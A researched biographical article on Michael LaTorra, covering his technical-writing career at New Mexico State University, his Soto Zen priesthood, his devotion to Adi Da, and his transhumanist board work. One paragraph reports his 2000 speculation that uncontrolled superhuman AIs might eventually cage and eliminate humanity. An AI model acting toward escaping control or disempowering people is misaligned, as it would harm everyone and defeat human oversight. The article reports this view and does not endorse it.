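# Michael LaTorra: technical writing teacher, Zen priest and transhumanist board member

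## Who was Michael LaTorra, and how did he earn his living?

Michael LaTorra (1953–2026) taught technical writing at New Mexico State University in Las Cruces and was a Soto Zen priest in the same city. He also sat on the boards of two transhumanist organisations: the World Transhumanist Association, an international membership body that renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008, and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank on the ethics of human enhancement. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's profile *Michael LaTorra*, revised in 2026, gives his years of birth and death. He died on 2 September 2026, according to *In Memory of Mike LaTorra* (2026), an obituary by his friend Lincoln Cannon that appeared four days later.

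Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, disease and restricted mental ability. Some definitions also include a prediction. *Cyborg Buddha*, an interview with the transhumanist James Hughes in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, defines a transhumanist as someone who believes that humans will eventually merge with technology and transcend their limitations. However, a person may want the freedom to live for centuries and still doubt that anyone will manage it. Transhumanists often discuss the singularity, a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and change becomes unpredictable. Soto Zen is a Japanese school of Buddhism shaped by the 13th-century teacher Dogen. Its central practice is seated meditation.

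LaTorra earned his living from technical writing, which he first did for companies and then taught, although what public reputation he had came from Zen and transhumanism. Most of the evidence for his technical writing career comes from short biographical notes, and the two most useful are undated. Both mention his priesthood, which he entered in 2004, and both use the name World Transhumanist Association, which was changed in 2008, so they probably date from between those years. Such notes often stay in use after their facts are out of date. Some time after the name change, the religion website Patheos introduced him in nearly the same words, with his board seats still in the present tense, but also mentioned his retirement.

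### Education and years in industry

LaTorra earned a BA in General Studies at New College of Florida, in Sarasota, with a concentration in Russian language and history, according to *Michael LaTorra, M.A*, a biography on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. The biography doesn't give a year for the degree. Based only on a birth year of 1953, he would have finished in the mid-1970s if he went straight from school to college.

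LaTorra's degree had no apparent connection to computers, but technical writers are expected to learn unfamiliar subjects. They explain a product or process plainly, in documents such as manuals, instructions and reports, to people who did not build it. LaTorra did this in industry for 15 years, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. *Michael LaTorra*, a note published by Metanexus, an organisation for dialogue between science and religion, describes the same period as work in information technology "in California's Silicon Valley and in other states". Both descriptions could be accurate if he wrote for technology firms. Neither includes the name of an employer or a product, so it is impossible to say what he wrote about, or how much of the 15 years he spent in California. If the years ran without a break up to his first teaching post in 2000, he started in about 1985.

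He also took an MA in Technical and Professional Communication at New Mexico State University, which later employed him. The university still offers a degree of that name, now entirely online. The year he received his is also unknown. It was not necessarily before 2000, because he may have been able to teach without a master's degree. The university's rules, at least in their recent form, accept equivalent experience in the field instead, and his 15 years as a working technical writer might well have counted.

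### Teaching in Las Cruces

According to Metanexus, LaTorra began teaching at New Mexico State in 2000. The Lifeboat Foundation says he taught "Technical Communication courses", without specifying which ones.

New Mexico State University's 2019 advertisement, *College Track Assistant Professor of Technical and Professional Communication*, gives a fair idea of what a teacher in LaTorra's position did. The job was in his field, at the rank that Metanexus gives him, and involved teaching four courses a semester. Candidates had to be able to teach Technical and Scientific Communication, an advanced version of that course, Business and Professional Communication, and general writing courses such as Rhetoric and Composition. LaTorra may not have taught all of these, but the first three are the core of the subject.

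The university has since renumbered and renamed the courses. New Mexico State University's current catalogue of English courses, *ENGL-ENGLISH*, lists the introductory one as Professional and Technical Communication. It is open to students who have passed first-year composition and introduces them to the documents and correspondence they will produce at work. They learn to identify a document's purpose, what its readers need to know and the organisation's constraints on the writer, and to choose a layout and visuals that help. They also practise explaining technical information to people without technical training, work in groups and give presentations.

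The advanced course, for students in their third year or above, adapts the work to each student's field. Students mainly write memos, letters, e-mails, reports, proposals and instructions, with attention to whether a reader can use them. They also question ideas like objectivity, neutrality and clarity, and research public debates about the conduct of science and technology. That last topic comes close to what LaTorra wrote about outside the classroom, but the similarity may mean little, because the wording is from the current catalogue and may well be later than his time there.

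### What "College Assistant Professor" meant

The notes differ over his title. Metanexus listed him as "College Assistant Professor of English". *Related Books by Michael LaTorra*, a page on the site Adi Da Up Close, describes him as a professor in the English Department. The site is about the spiritual teacher Adi Da Samraj, and LaTorra was a devotee of his. The page is undated, but it uses the name Humanity+, so it must be from 2008 or later. The Mormon Transhumanist Association likewise calls him a retired professor of English.

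Metanexus's version is the one to follow because it matches a specific rank at New Mexico State University, where the word "College" has a technical meaning. Under *6.35*, its rule on non-tenure-track appointments, the university gives the titles college instructor, college assistant professor, college associate professor and college professor to people it hires mainly to teach. The two junior ranks require a master's degree or equivalent experience, and the two senior ones require a doctorate or its equivalent. College faculty can rise through these ranks but cannot gain tenure, which would give them a permanent post.

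In practice, a college assistant professor works from year to year. The university can renew a regular appointment any number of times and encourages departments to do so for stability, but it doesn't have to renew or give a reason for declining. After the first year, it must give the teacher six months' notice if it declines. College faculty cannot vote on personnel matters, and their tenured and tenure-track colleagues decide whether they can vote on anything else. Otherwise they are ordinary faculty members. They appear in the catalogue under their departments, can lead research grants, and can supervise theses if the graduate faculty admits them. As a guideline, the university wants the three lower college ranks to make up no more than a quarter of the faculty on its main campus. These terms come from the October 2018 text and may differ from those LaTorra started on in 2000.

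The Lifeboat Foundation says that he "became a college professor", which in everyday American English means that he taught at a college. At New Mexico State, however, College Professor is the highest of the four ranks, and there is no sign that he held it. He could have been promoted to College Associate Professor after the Metanexus note appeared, but the later notes are not exact enough to show whether he was.

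LaTorra's rank also suggests how he spent his working days. New Mexico State University's *Assistant Professor Position-College Track* (2021) and its *College Assistant Professor*, an advertisement that closed in March 2026, still list a load of four courses a semester in a nine-month post. If LaTorra carried that load for twenty years, he taught about 160 classes, presumably mostly to students who didn't plan to become writers. The Mormon Transhumanist Association writes of his "academic work" on transhumanism, religion and spirituality. He did publish on those subjects, but the university hired people at his rank to teach writing and did not normally expect them to do research.

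His background in industry suited the job. In both 2019 and 2021 the department said it was interested in candidates who had worked in the field and knew its best practices. In its 2019 advertisement, it also called for three years of teaching experience, which a writer coming straight from a company would not have had. Either LaTorra had taught somewhere before 2000, or the department asked for less at the time.

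LaTorra must have retired between 2020 and 2026, but the exact year is uncertain. Cannon says he spent more than two decades at the university, which, counting from 2000, means he stayed until at least 2020. The Mormon Transhumanist Association called him a retired professor in a version of its profile published while he was alive.

### *A Warrior Blends with Life*

LaTorra published his one known book during his years in industry. *A Warrior Blends with Life: A Modern Tao* (LaTorra, 1993) is a personal reading of the *Tao Te Ching*, the short, cryptic Chinese classic traditionally attributed to Lao-tzu. North Atlantic Books published the 184-page paperback in June 1993, when LaTorra was about forty and more than ten years away from becoming a Zen priest.

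According to the description on Adi Da Up Close, LaTorra's training in the internal martial arts and "the new physics" both influenced his reading. The internal martial arts are a family of Chinese disciplines, including t'ai chi, that put relaxation and balance ahead of muscular force. The title evidently comes from this training. Popular writers of the period used "the new physics" to mean relativity and quantum mechanics, often suggesting that modern science had caught up with Eastern mysticism. LaTorra applied the old text to contemporary life, and much of the result was practical advice.

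According to Hadar Shapir, one of two readers whose comments appear on the same page, the book opens with the legend of Lao-tzu, who leaves the palace on an ox, meets a guard at the edge of Chinese territory and gives him the *Tao Te Ching*. It returns to the guard's story at the end. Some of the advice, such as keeping everything simple, is typical of books on Taoism, but other passages are more distinctive. Shapir quotes the line "when there are free markets, the people's needs are met", presumably LaTorra's version of Lao-tzu's counsel that rulers should leave people alone. The book also describes an afterlife that includes an earthlike paradise where people still live and die, which LaTorra placed one realm below heaven and six above the earth. The other reader, Paul Schroder, found the advice clear and concise. Both comments are warm, and the page links to a place to buy the book, so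 they are better evidence of its contents than of its quality.

The Lifeboat Foundation makes the bolder claim that this is "the only book on spirituality from that time to mention nanotechnology", meaning the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The foundation offers no support for this, and it would be very hard to establish. Publishers brought out a great many spiritual books in the early 1990s, "from that time" has no clear limits, and a passing mention in any other book would refute the claim. The narrower claim that the book mentions nanotechnology is more believable and more interesting. If it does, LaTorra was already combining speculative technology with spiritual teaching in 1993, while he was still writing for industry and before he held any position in Zen or in organised transhumanism.

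## What was his training and role as a Zen teacher?

LaTorra became a Zen priest in 2004, at about fifty, and for some years afterwards he led a small Zen group in Las Cruces. His biographies leave out when he took up Zen and who ordained him.

LaTorra wrote in *Recognizing Bhagavan*, an undated memoir, that he first encountered Buddhism in a class at Antioch College and that his experience with psychedelics there confirmed the Buddhist view of the world for him. This was apparently before the spring of 1972, when he was at most nineteen, so he probably started at Antioch and finished his degree at New College of Florida. By 1974 he was practising with the Arica Institute, whose teaching he compared to that of the mystic G. I. Gurdjieff. The memoir is about his devotion to Adi Da Samraj and doesn't cover how he came to Zen.

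### Ordination and lineage

Hogaku McGuire is the most likely person to have ordained LaTorra. McGuire trained in Long Beach, California, under Soyu Matsuoka, a Japanese priest who had come to the United States in 1939. According to the Order of Clear Mind Zen's *About*, McGuire founded Daibutsuji ("Great Buddha Temple") in Las Cruces in 1987. LaTorra later led a temple of the same name in the same city. The other obvious candidate is Harvey Daiho Hilbert, a Vietnam veteran and psychotherapist who studied under McGuire, but Hilbert received authority to teach only in 2005, a year too late to have ordained LaTorra. This evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests that LaTorra was ordained in Matsuoka's branch of Soto Zen.

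LaTorra's training may have been short. Hilbert, writing under his Zen name, Daiho (2011), recalled in *Training Fund* that he took lay vows in 1998. He became a priest two years later. If LaTorra trained at that pace, he could have started Zen after he began teaching at New Mexico State in 2000.

In Soto Zen, becoming a priest is an early step. At a ceremony called *shukke tokudo*, or "leaving home", the candidate takes vows and receives a robe and bowls. The new priest can then help to conduct services and instruct beginners, normally under a teacher. Dharma transmission comes later, when a teacher recognises the priest as a successor, who can then teach independently, ordain others and name successors. The Californian teacher Nyoze Demian Kwong, for example, became a novice in 2009, in 2012 finished his training at Eiheiji, one of the school's two head temples in Japan, and received transmission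 in 2014, according to the biography *Nyoze Demian Kwong*. He completed further ceremonies at both head temples in 2015, and the Soto school recognises him as an international teacher.

There is no evidence that LaTorra received transmission. The transhumanist groups he belonged to described him in their notes as a priest, president and abbot, but never as a *roshi*, the title of respect that both McGuire and Hilbert had. This is only weak evidence that he did not receive transmission, since few transhumanist readers would have noticed that the title was missing.

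LaTorra could have led a temple without being ordained as a priest, at least in Matsuoka's line. Matsuoka gave students responsibilities early and treated priesthood as a credential. In rbmcdaniel.ca's *Michael Elliston*, his student Elliston recalls being told to become a priest "so that others will listen to you". In the order Elliston went on to head, Kuya Minogue already had a Zen centre and students when she received a priest's robe and bowls, according to Smith's *Sakarui Ji Zen Leader Deepens Giving with Retreat*.

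Matsuoka broke with the Soto authorities in Japan and did not register his priests with them. Daiho wrote that by 2011 Elliston was the only teacher in the line who had gone back for a formal transmission that the school accepted. Hilbert was considering doing the same, which would require a three-month retreat in Atlanta and $1,500 in fees. He had also applied to the American Zen Teachers Association and heard that his chances were worse than even, partly because of the line's reputation. If LaTorra's ordination came from McGuire, Soto headquarters probably had no record of it.

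### The centre in Las Cruces

McGuire opened a second Daibutsuji in 1998 at Cloudcroft, in the mountains about ninety miles from Las Cruces. Hilbert drove there every week, on roads that snow could close. In Organ Mountain Zen's *Memorial* (2012), a tribute he posted after McGuire's death, Hilbert described him as a former Marine who approached practice like an engineer, kept his groups small and disliked the internet. The two men argued about the invasion of Iraq, poverty and immigration. Hilbert wanted Zen to address social problems, while McGuire taught personal responsibility.

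Hilbert re-established the Zen Center of Las Cruces, then left it in 2005 to pursue this "socially engaged" practice, according to Organ Mountain Zen, the group he leads. That date is probably too early, because he was still planning meetings of an engaged Zen group at the centre in February 2006 (Organ Mountain Zen (2006), in *Engaged Zen*). That May, a local reporter counted him among the centre's three priests (Ramirez (2006), in *Holiday honors sacrifice of Las Cruces residents, veterans*). LaTorra, who had been a priest for two years, was presumably another.

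The centre was a modest adobe house on South Mesquite. Jones (2007) reported in *Zen Center's Buddha Stolen* that someone had stolen a statue of the Buddha from its rock garden. In the Order of Clear Mind Zen's *Press Release* (2010), Hilbert announced that a separate centre would open on Alameda Boulevard in August 2010, with meditation every morning and evening, a longer sitting each month and a retreat each quarter. He closed it in June 2012 because he or a fellow priest too often drove there and sat alone. Evidently few people in Las Cruces wanted to meditate in a group, and the abbot of a Zen centre there was probably responsible for a house and a handful of regulars.

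LaTorra's earliest recorded title is President of the Zen Center of Las Cruces, from a Lifeboat Foundation note probably written between 2004 and 2008. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) described him as President of the Daibutsuji Zen Temple in two notes, *Where is Heaven?* (May 2014) and *Buddhism & Transhumanism* (July 2014). The Mormon Transhumanist Association described him as abbot of the Zen Center of Las Cruces in *Michael LaTorra explains Buddhist Transhumanism in a nutshell* (December 2015). While he was alive, the association's profile of him also described him, in the present tense, as abbot. Cannon wrote that he presided "for a time" over Daibutsuji, which suggests that he stepped down before his death, but there is no date for this.

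The two names probably belonged to one group by then, since each of these notes contains only one of them. One person could also easily have been both president and abbot in so small a group, since a president usually heads the board of a non-profit corporation and an abbot heads a temple.

LaTorra also taught beginners. The friend who wrote the 2015 article had attended a meditation session in 2014 that LaTorra designed for Western newcomers to Buddhism. The friend did not reach enlightenment but came away with "part of the cosmic flavor of Buddhism" and wanted to go again.

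### Sitting, enlightenment and gurus

*Trans-Spirit* (LaTorra, 2005), which mainly proposes a scientific study of spiritual experience, also sets out LaTorra's view of practice. He followed Dogen, who taught that *zazen*, Zen seated meditation, is "practice-realization", meaning that sitting is already enlightenment rather than a way to reach it later. He contrasted this with the belief that enlightenment permanently transforms a person, ends fear, sorrow, anger and even death, and brings supernatural powers. For him, enlightenment was "simply being awake and knowing that you are awake", and it brought no secret knowledge of where the universe came from or where it is going. He allowed that some people have a more intense form of this realisation. Meditation can prepare a person for it but doesn't guarantee it, and it often comes outside meditation.

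LaTorra recommended a moderate daily practice with only occasional intensive sessions, and he vouched for the benefits from his own experience and from published research. Moderation fits well with Dogen's view that sitting is itself the realisation, because on that view sitting ten hours a day brings nobody closer to it.

LaTorra thought too much meditation could do real damage. He relied mainly on Tan Kheng Khoo, a meditation teacher with 25 years' experience who had met several students harmed by the practice. Khoo warned that meditating for several hours at a stretch may lead to psychosis. He described lay people who spent a month in Thai monasteries, meditating eight to ten hours a day and eating nothing after midday, and claimed that this drove "quite a few" of them crazy, especially without guidance. LaTorra added that some people's brains put them at particular risk, such as those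 prone to temporal lobe epilepsy. He also recognized that cause and effect might be reversed, with people who are already unwell being drawn to meditate excessively.

One teacher's recollections can show that such cases occur but not how common they are, since there is no count of the students who came to no harm. Khoo also put much of the blame on lack of guidance, which is a difficulty for LaTorra because he was almost as worried about the people who offer guidance.

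LaTorra called the promise of enlightenment "the biggest lure leading into the cultist trap". Spiritual masters had traditionally expected unquestioning obedience, and students had few ways to tell a competent master from a fraud. People had lost their money, families, careers and even their minds to cults. He hoped that scientific testing of spiritual practices would make it unnecessary to take a master on faith. His phrase "questionable gurus" leaves open that some gurus are good. As examples of sources with "documented evidence of cultic abuse", he gave a book by Geoffrey Falk and the Daism Research Index, an online collection.

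### Adi Da Samraj

Daism is a name for the movement around Adi Da Samraj (1939–2008), an American born Franklin Jones. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *ADIDAM TIMELINE*, he began teaching in 1972, the year his spiritual autobiography *The Knee of Listening* came out, and proclaimed himself an incarnation of God in 1974. In 1985 a series of newspaper exposés led to hostile coverage of the movement across the United States. Adi Da died in Fiji, where he had acquired an island.

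LaTorra's attachment to Adi Da began some thirty years before the 2005 paper. According to his memoir, a friend at the Arica Institute gave him *The Knee of Listening* in 1974. He spent about a year as a correspondence student, meditating twice a day and following the prescribed diet and exercise, and in March 1976 he drove alone from Florida to California to see the guru. He sat before Adi Da in a small room with about a dozen other newcomers. He wrote that he could detect no ego in Adi Da and saw glints of light coming from his skin. Then, by his account, he thought "You are the Lord", Adi Da looked him in the eye, and the room vanished. LaTorra concluded that Adi Da was divine, and he wrote that this certainty "has never left me".

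The memoir is a believer's testimony about events decades earlier. Adi Da Up Close, which published it, exists to answer Adi Da's critics, although the official organisation doesn't run it, as Integral World explains. The note above the memoir calls LaTorra a retired associate professor, so the note, if not the memoir, probably dates from 2020 or later. It also describes him as a Zen priest and a "Third Congregation devotee", which is one of the movement's classes of membership.

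If his memory was right, LaTorra already believed that Adi Da was divine when he cited the Daism Research Index as evidence of cultic abuse. The sentence that cites it does not name Adi Da, and none of Adi Da's books is in the paper's references. The memoir contains nothing about the paper, and LaTorra seems to have left no explanation. His certainty may have been less constant than he remembered, but there is no sign that he broke with Adi Da.

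The paper is also hard to reconcile with how LaTorra interpreted his own experience. It advises researchers to ignore people's interpretations of their spiritual experiences and look at the circumstances instead, and it lists absolute certainty and a sensation of floating among the feelings to watch for. By those rules, what happened in 1976 would be evidence about LaTorra's nervous system, not evidence that Adi Da was God.

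By 2014 LaTorra was teaching Adi Da's ideas in public. In *Where is Heaven?*, a talk to a conference on religion and transhumanism, he presented Adi Da's seven stages of life. The first three cover physical growth from childhood to maturity, the fourth is a turn to spiritual life, and the fifth and sixth bring subtler experience and self-realisation. LaTorra considered the seventh, "divine enlightenment", to be Adi Da's unique contribution. He also described Adi Da's "cosmic mandala", a set of coloured rings that represent planes of existence, with human life in the yellow ring and a white star at the centre as the gateway to a divine domain. He read out two devotees' accounts of visits to higher planes. He spoke as a Zen priest and referred to Adi Da's devotees as if he were not one of them.

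This is very different from the idea that enlightenment is simply being awake. His account of the self had also changed. In a passage that the Lifeboat Foundation quotes, he accepted the Buddhist claim that there is no self or soul, but added that he existed in some form and wanted to continue indefinitely. In 2014 he told his audience that the same doctrine means a person's experience has no essential being, and said, "You really exist in some fundamental sense."

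The Mormon Transhumanist Association's profile calls LaTorra both a "formal devotee" of Adi Da and a Zen priest, and he seems to have found no conflict between the two. Cannon remembered him believing that religions differ in name but not in their most important function. LaTorra spoke of "the Great Tradition of human spirituality", a phrase he borrowed from Adi Da, and thought the similarities among religions pointed to something innate in people. That belief would let him practice zazen and revere an American guru without contradiction, but it doesn't explain the 2005 citation, which was about how a movement treated its members.

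## How did he enter transhumanism, and what did he do on its boards?

By May 2000 LaTorra was posting to the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group formed around Max More's Extropy Institute. He was a director of the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) by July 2006 and of the IEET by March 2007. He seems to have left no account of how he came to the movement, so how he joined is partly guesswork.

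### The Extropians

The Extropians took their name from "extropy", which they meant as the opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. They were most active in the 1990s, largely online. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *a double feature on the extropians*, describes them as techno-optimist libertarians and names the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson as prominent members. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) portrayed them more critically, as Californian computer geeks who wanted to push every technology forward as fast as possible and get rid of governments, moral strictures and eventually humanity. Ten years later, Goertzel was chairing a transhumanist board on which LaTorra sat.

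LaTorra's earliest known messages to the list followed the death of another member, Sasha Chislenko. Yudkowsky (2000) posted a farewell, *Re: Our friend Sasha Chislenko is dead*, on 9 May. Chislenko had hoped to upload his mind into a worldwide computer network. Two days later, in *Our friend Sasha*, LaTorra (2000) recalled sending Chislenko a passage from the Dalai Lama, which Chislenko had put on his website. In the passage, the Dalai Lama allowed that someone who worked for a long time with a sufficiently advanced computer might be reborn in it. LaTorra doubted that any computer of the day could hold a human mind, but part of him hoped that Chislenko's mind still lived on a machine somewhere.

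LaTorra had therefore been in touch with at least one Extropian before May 2000. He also wrote like a regular. In *Consciousness and its vehicles*, a message of 12 May, LaTorra (2000) explained the singularity to someone new to the idea, sorted opinion about it into three camps and invited Yudkowsky, by first name, to correct the summary.

It is harder to say how long he had been reading the list. According to Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, the surviving archives start in 1996, so any earlier messages may be lost. He had worked in Silicon Valley and could have met the Extropians in California, but he could as easily have found them online from New Mexico. His 1993 book reportedly mentioned nanotechnology, a favourite Extropian subject, but there is no evidence that he was among them in the 1990s.

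On the list he was already trying to fit Buddhism and technology together. Another member, Dan Fabulich, objected that Buddhists believe people can return as grasshoppers, which have far too little processing power to host a human mind. LaTorra replied that such a rebirth is extremely rare. He said that in Buddhist teaching no soul moves between lives, only an energy, much as one billiard ball passes its momentum to another, and that this energy can go to several people at once. He then asked whether the internet could host a human consciousness, and how anyone would know if it did.

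He was wary of superhuman AI. He wanted to "keep a lid on AI's" until people could merge with them, so that the machines would be us and not our competitors. If control proved impossible, he expected good results at first, but he thought that over centuries AIs would cage and then eliminate *Homo sapiens*, as he suspected *Homo sapiens* had done to the Neanderthals. That comparison was the only support he offered, and he ended by asking whether people were qualified to judge this.

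He was more exuberant that September, after a list member called Emlyn argued that humans might live for thousands of years but would always have limits. In *Re: Ye Are Gods* (2000), LaTorra saw no reason to presume that limits would always remain. He wrote that people could become like the Olympian gods and might one day gain absolute power in a universe of their own, made by compressing 20 kilograms of matter. He granted that this would take technology nobody had developed yet.

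### Cryonics

In the same year LaTorra signed up with the Alcor Life Extension Foundation for cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperature after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. This was a more serious step than posting to a list, because it involves legal and financial arrangements in advance. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he later joined the Society for Universal Immortalism, a religious group that looks to science to overcome death.

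Chislenko's death may have influenced LaTorra's decision to sign up for cryonics. A member of the list had pointed out that Chislenko was "neither frozen nor uploaded", in a discussion whose subject line was about the success of cryonics arrangements. But the Lifeboat Foundation gives only the year LaTorra signed up, so he may have done so before Chislenko died. It is also unclear whether LaTorra kept the arrangement and what happened after his death, because neither Cannon's obituary nor the Mormon Transhumanist Association's profile mentions cryonics.

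### A seat on the World Transhumanist Association

The WTA, which Bostrom founded, was much broader than the Extropian circle and had a board from 2001. When James Hughes resigned as its executive director in November 2006, he put its active membership at about 3,800 people in more than a hundred countries. The association had one staff member, and Hughes had run it without a salary. In his resignation statement, published in *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006), he listed jobs he had never found time to start, including a professional website, grant applications and a board of advisers. He also mentioned "tumultuous arguments" among the directors.

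Those directors set the association's policy goals and oversaw the work towards them, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *2008 World Transhumanist Association Board Elections*. Members elected them for two-year terms. An executive director ran the daily business under their direction. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Job Opening* shows that this post was still voluntary in December 2008. With so few staff, directors may well have done some of the work themselves, but there is no record of what LaTorra did.

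The date of his first election is also missing. The earliest firm date for his time on the board is still July 2006, which comes from Cannon's recollection of one vote. The five seats that members filled in January 2008 ran until January 2010. LaTorra won a seat in January 2009, so he probably belonged to a separate group of directors whose terms began in odd years. If he had always been in that group, he joined the board no later than January 2005. He could also have filled a vacancy, or served from 2006 to 2008 and then sat out a year.

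### The vote on the Mormon Transhumanist Association

That month the board agreed to make the Mormon Transhumanist Association an affiliate. Cannon (2017), in *Brief History of the Mormon Transhumanist Association*, dates its founding to 3 March 2006 and counts 14 members in May and 29 by the end of the year. The group's constitution combined the Transhumanist Declaration, a statement of the wider movement's principles, with a Mormon affirmation.

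The decision mattered because many members of the WTA doubted that a believer in God could be a transhumanist. Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*, described "vigorous discussions" of the question and reported 2004 and 2005 surveys of more than 1,100 members. About 62% were secular and 24% religious or spiritual in some way. Only 2% were Buddhists. Ninety-three percent agreed that they expected human progress to come from human accomplishment and not from divine intervention, grace or redemption.

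A Zen priest on the board was already an exception, but this membership could accept him more easily than a Mormon group, because Buddhism doesn't require belief in a creator and Mormonism involves belief in God. By admitting the Mormon group, the directors in effect accepted that religious people could organise as transhumanists without giving up their religion. Cannon (2010) explained in *MTA Affiliation and Unaffiliation with Humanity+* that the group's voting members also became voting members of the WTA. They could therefore help choose its directors.

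Cannon thought the vote helped establish the legitimacy of Mormon transhumanism within the movement. He had co-founded the Mormon group and was its president at the time, so he was well placed to know but not neutral. The practical benefit is hard to measure. Membership reached 104 in 2010 and 631 in 2016, so most of the growth came long after the vote.

Cannon credited LaTorra "and his fellow board members" and gave no vote count. LaTorra very likely voted in favour, since Cannon probably would not have used an obituary to thank him for a decision he had opposed. It is unknown whether he argued for the affiliation or simply went along with it.

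### Humanity+ and the split of 2010

In January 2009, members elected LaTorra to one of five seats on the renamed Humanity+ board for 2009–2010. The other winners were Sonia Arrison, George Dvorsky, Goertzel and Todd Huffman, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board*. Three more directors received one-year terms.

A year later much of the old Humanity+ leadership left. The IEET (2010) announced that Bostrom, Hughes, Dvorsky and Mike Treder were stepping down, while LaTorra and Goertzel would remain and Goertzel would take the chair. All six also had positions at the IEET, and LaTorra stayed with both organisations. One reader commented below the announcement that this looked like a formal "divorce" between the two. The reader was pleased, and hoped Humanity+ would concentrate on radical futurism while the IEET worked on mainstream policy.

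On 6 April 2010 the new Humanity+ board ended the affiliation programme that had admitted the Mormons. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity+ Affiliation Program Terminated* (2010) lists seven groups that lost their status. One was the IEET, which LaTorra helped to direct while he was also on the Humanity+ board.

Cannon suspected that religion was the real reason. He argued that Humanity+ wanted a more mainstream image and could not drop the Mormons alone without looking anti-religious, so it dropped everyone. He pointed to two incidents from the same period: Humanity+ had worried about acknowledging a Mormon contribution to one of its projects, and it had refused a request about money. His account is suggestive, but it is only one side's interpretation. The public explanation was that Humanity+ was reassessing its goals and its criteria for affiliates, according to the Mormon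 Transhumanist Association's *Affiliation Renewed with Humanity+* (2010), which announced in October that the two groups were affiliated again. The quick renewal makes lasting hostility to religion unlikely, although it doesn't rule out that Humanity+ was embarrassed by the affiliation in April.

LaTorra's elected term covered both decisions. He may not have completed it, since Dvorsky had left halfway through an identical term, but the January announcement suggests that LaTorra meant to. There is no record of how he voted in April or October.

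He remained friendly with the Mormon group. In 2014 he and Cannon shared a hotel room to save money the night before a conference on religion and transhumanism in the San Francisco Bay Area. LaTorra told Cannon that Mormon transhumanists had a "unique role" in the next stages of human evolution. After watching their volunteers at work, he said he would invite them onto his "Away Team" if he ever colonised another world. At the conference, LaTorra called religious transhumanists "a terrible minority". He recalled IEET surveys in which Buddhists were the largest religious group, at about 8%, with Mormons second.

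### When did he leave the boards?

LaTorra's Humanity+ term should have ended around January 2011, but on 15 July 2014 the IEET described him as a director of both organisations. Six weeks earlier, in a May note about his conference talk, it had mentioned only his seat on the IEET board. He may have won further terms at Humanity+, and the May note may have been incomplete.

The July note could also have been a reused old biography. The next day, the IEET reposted its 2007 announcement of the Cyborg Buddha Project almost unchanged, including its claim that Dvorsky had won a blogging award "this year". Text the IEET posted that week is therefore weak evidence of who was then on another organisation's board. LaTorra's service on the Humanity+ board is well established for 2009 and the start of 2010, likely for the rest of 2010, and doubtful after that.

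He served longer on the IEET's board. The institute called him a director in March 2007 and in both 2014 notes. It still filed a post about him under "Directors" in January 2016, although website categories can go out of date. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's profile, revised after his death, says he had served on both boards but gives no dates.

### Trans-Spirit and the Cyborg Buddha Project

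LaTorra's own work is easier to identify in two IEET-related activities than in the boards' decisions. One was Trans-Spirit, an email discussion list. Hughes traced it to a conference on transhumanism and religion that the WTA sponsored at the University of Toronto in the summer of 2004, the year LaTorra became a priest. The list covered neurotheology (the study of what happens in the brain during religious experience) and the possible use of neurotechnology for spiritual ends. It shared its name with LaTorra's 2005 paper. By 2007 he was running the list, and its topics also included neuroethics and altered states of consciousness. It is unclear who started it, how many people subscribed or when it closed.

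The Cyborg Buddha Project grew out of the same interests. The IEET (2007) announced it on 25 March 2007, with Hughes, LaTorra and Dvorsky in charge. The project aimed to promote discussion of how neuroscience and neurotechnology would affect happiness, spirituality, moral behaviour, meditation and "cognitive liberty", the freedom to alter one's own mind. The institute considered the project timely because researchers were testing devices to measure empathy and vulnerability to temptation, and some conservative Christians were debating whether parents should "fix" gay children before birth. Despite its name, the project welcomed people of any faith or none.

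Each man contributed work he was already doing. Hughes, a former Buddhist monk, was writing a book with the working title *Cyborg Buddha: Using Neurotechnology to Become Better People*. Dvorsky, a practising Buddhist, wrote a blog and made podcasts. LaTorra ran Trans-Spirit. The announcement included no budget, research plan or publication schedule, and the project seems to have been mainly a shared name for the three men's separate work.

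There is no sign that Hughes's book came out. The IEET used "CyborgBuddha" as a category on its website and was still filing posts under it in January 2016, including one about an article by LaTorra on Buddhist transhumanism. The project also reached Buddhist readers through the Tricycle interview, but Hughes was the only one interviewed. Eskow, the interviewer, wrote that Hughes led the project with two board members, "one of whom is a Zen priest", but did not name LaTorra.

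## What did he argue about technology and awakening, and how did critics respond?

From 2004 until at least 2022, LaTorra argued that technology could help people towards awakening, but he came to expect less of it. In 2004 he hoped science would learn to produce spiritual experiences at will. In 2014 he thought technology could supply health, wealth and free time, but that awakening would still have to come from practice.

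### A science of religious experience

LaTorra presented "Trans-Spirit" at the University of Toronto in 2004, and the IEET's Journal of Evolution and Technology published it in August 2005. The paper proposes research and reports no experiment of his own. He wanted to reach a complete scientific understanding of religious and spiritual phenomena, and to develop ways to induce and control them for the good of individuals and society.

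LaTorra divided the subject into three levels. Level A ("abstract") is doctrine and theology. Level B ("basic") is what people do to bring on feelings such as unity or bliss, including prayer, chanting, fasting and meditation. Level C ("concrete") is the body and brain. He wanted researchers to explain Level B in terms of Level C and to ignore Level A "for the medium term".

LaTorra set doctrine aside mainly because people of different religions, or of none, get similar effects from the same practices. A Christian may see Christ where a Hindu in a similar state sees Krishna. Christian doctrine can't explain the Hindu's vision, but the physiology of the state might explain both. This doesn't prove either doctrine false, since a god could answer everyone's prayers, and LaTorra didn't claim otherwise. He assumed that physical explanations are preferable to supernatural ones.

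He also thought arguments about doctrine were useless. Most people take up the religion they grew up with, and he compared debating a believer to debating someone madly in love. He objected on tactical grounds too, warning that transhumanists would not reach their goals "by turning the majority of religious believers against us".

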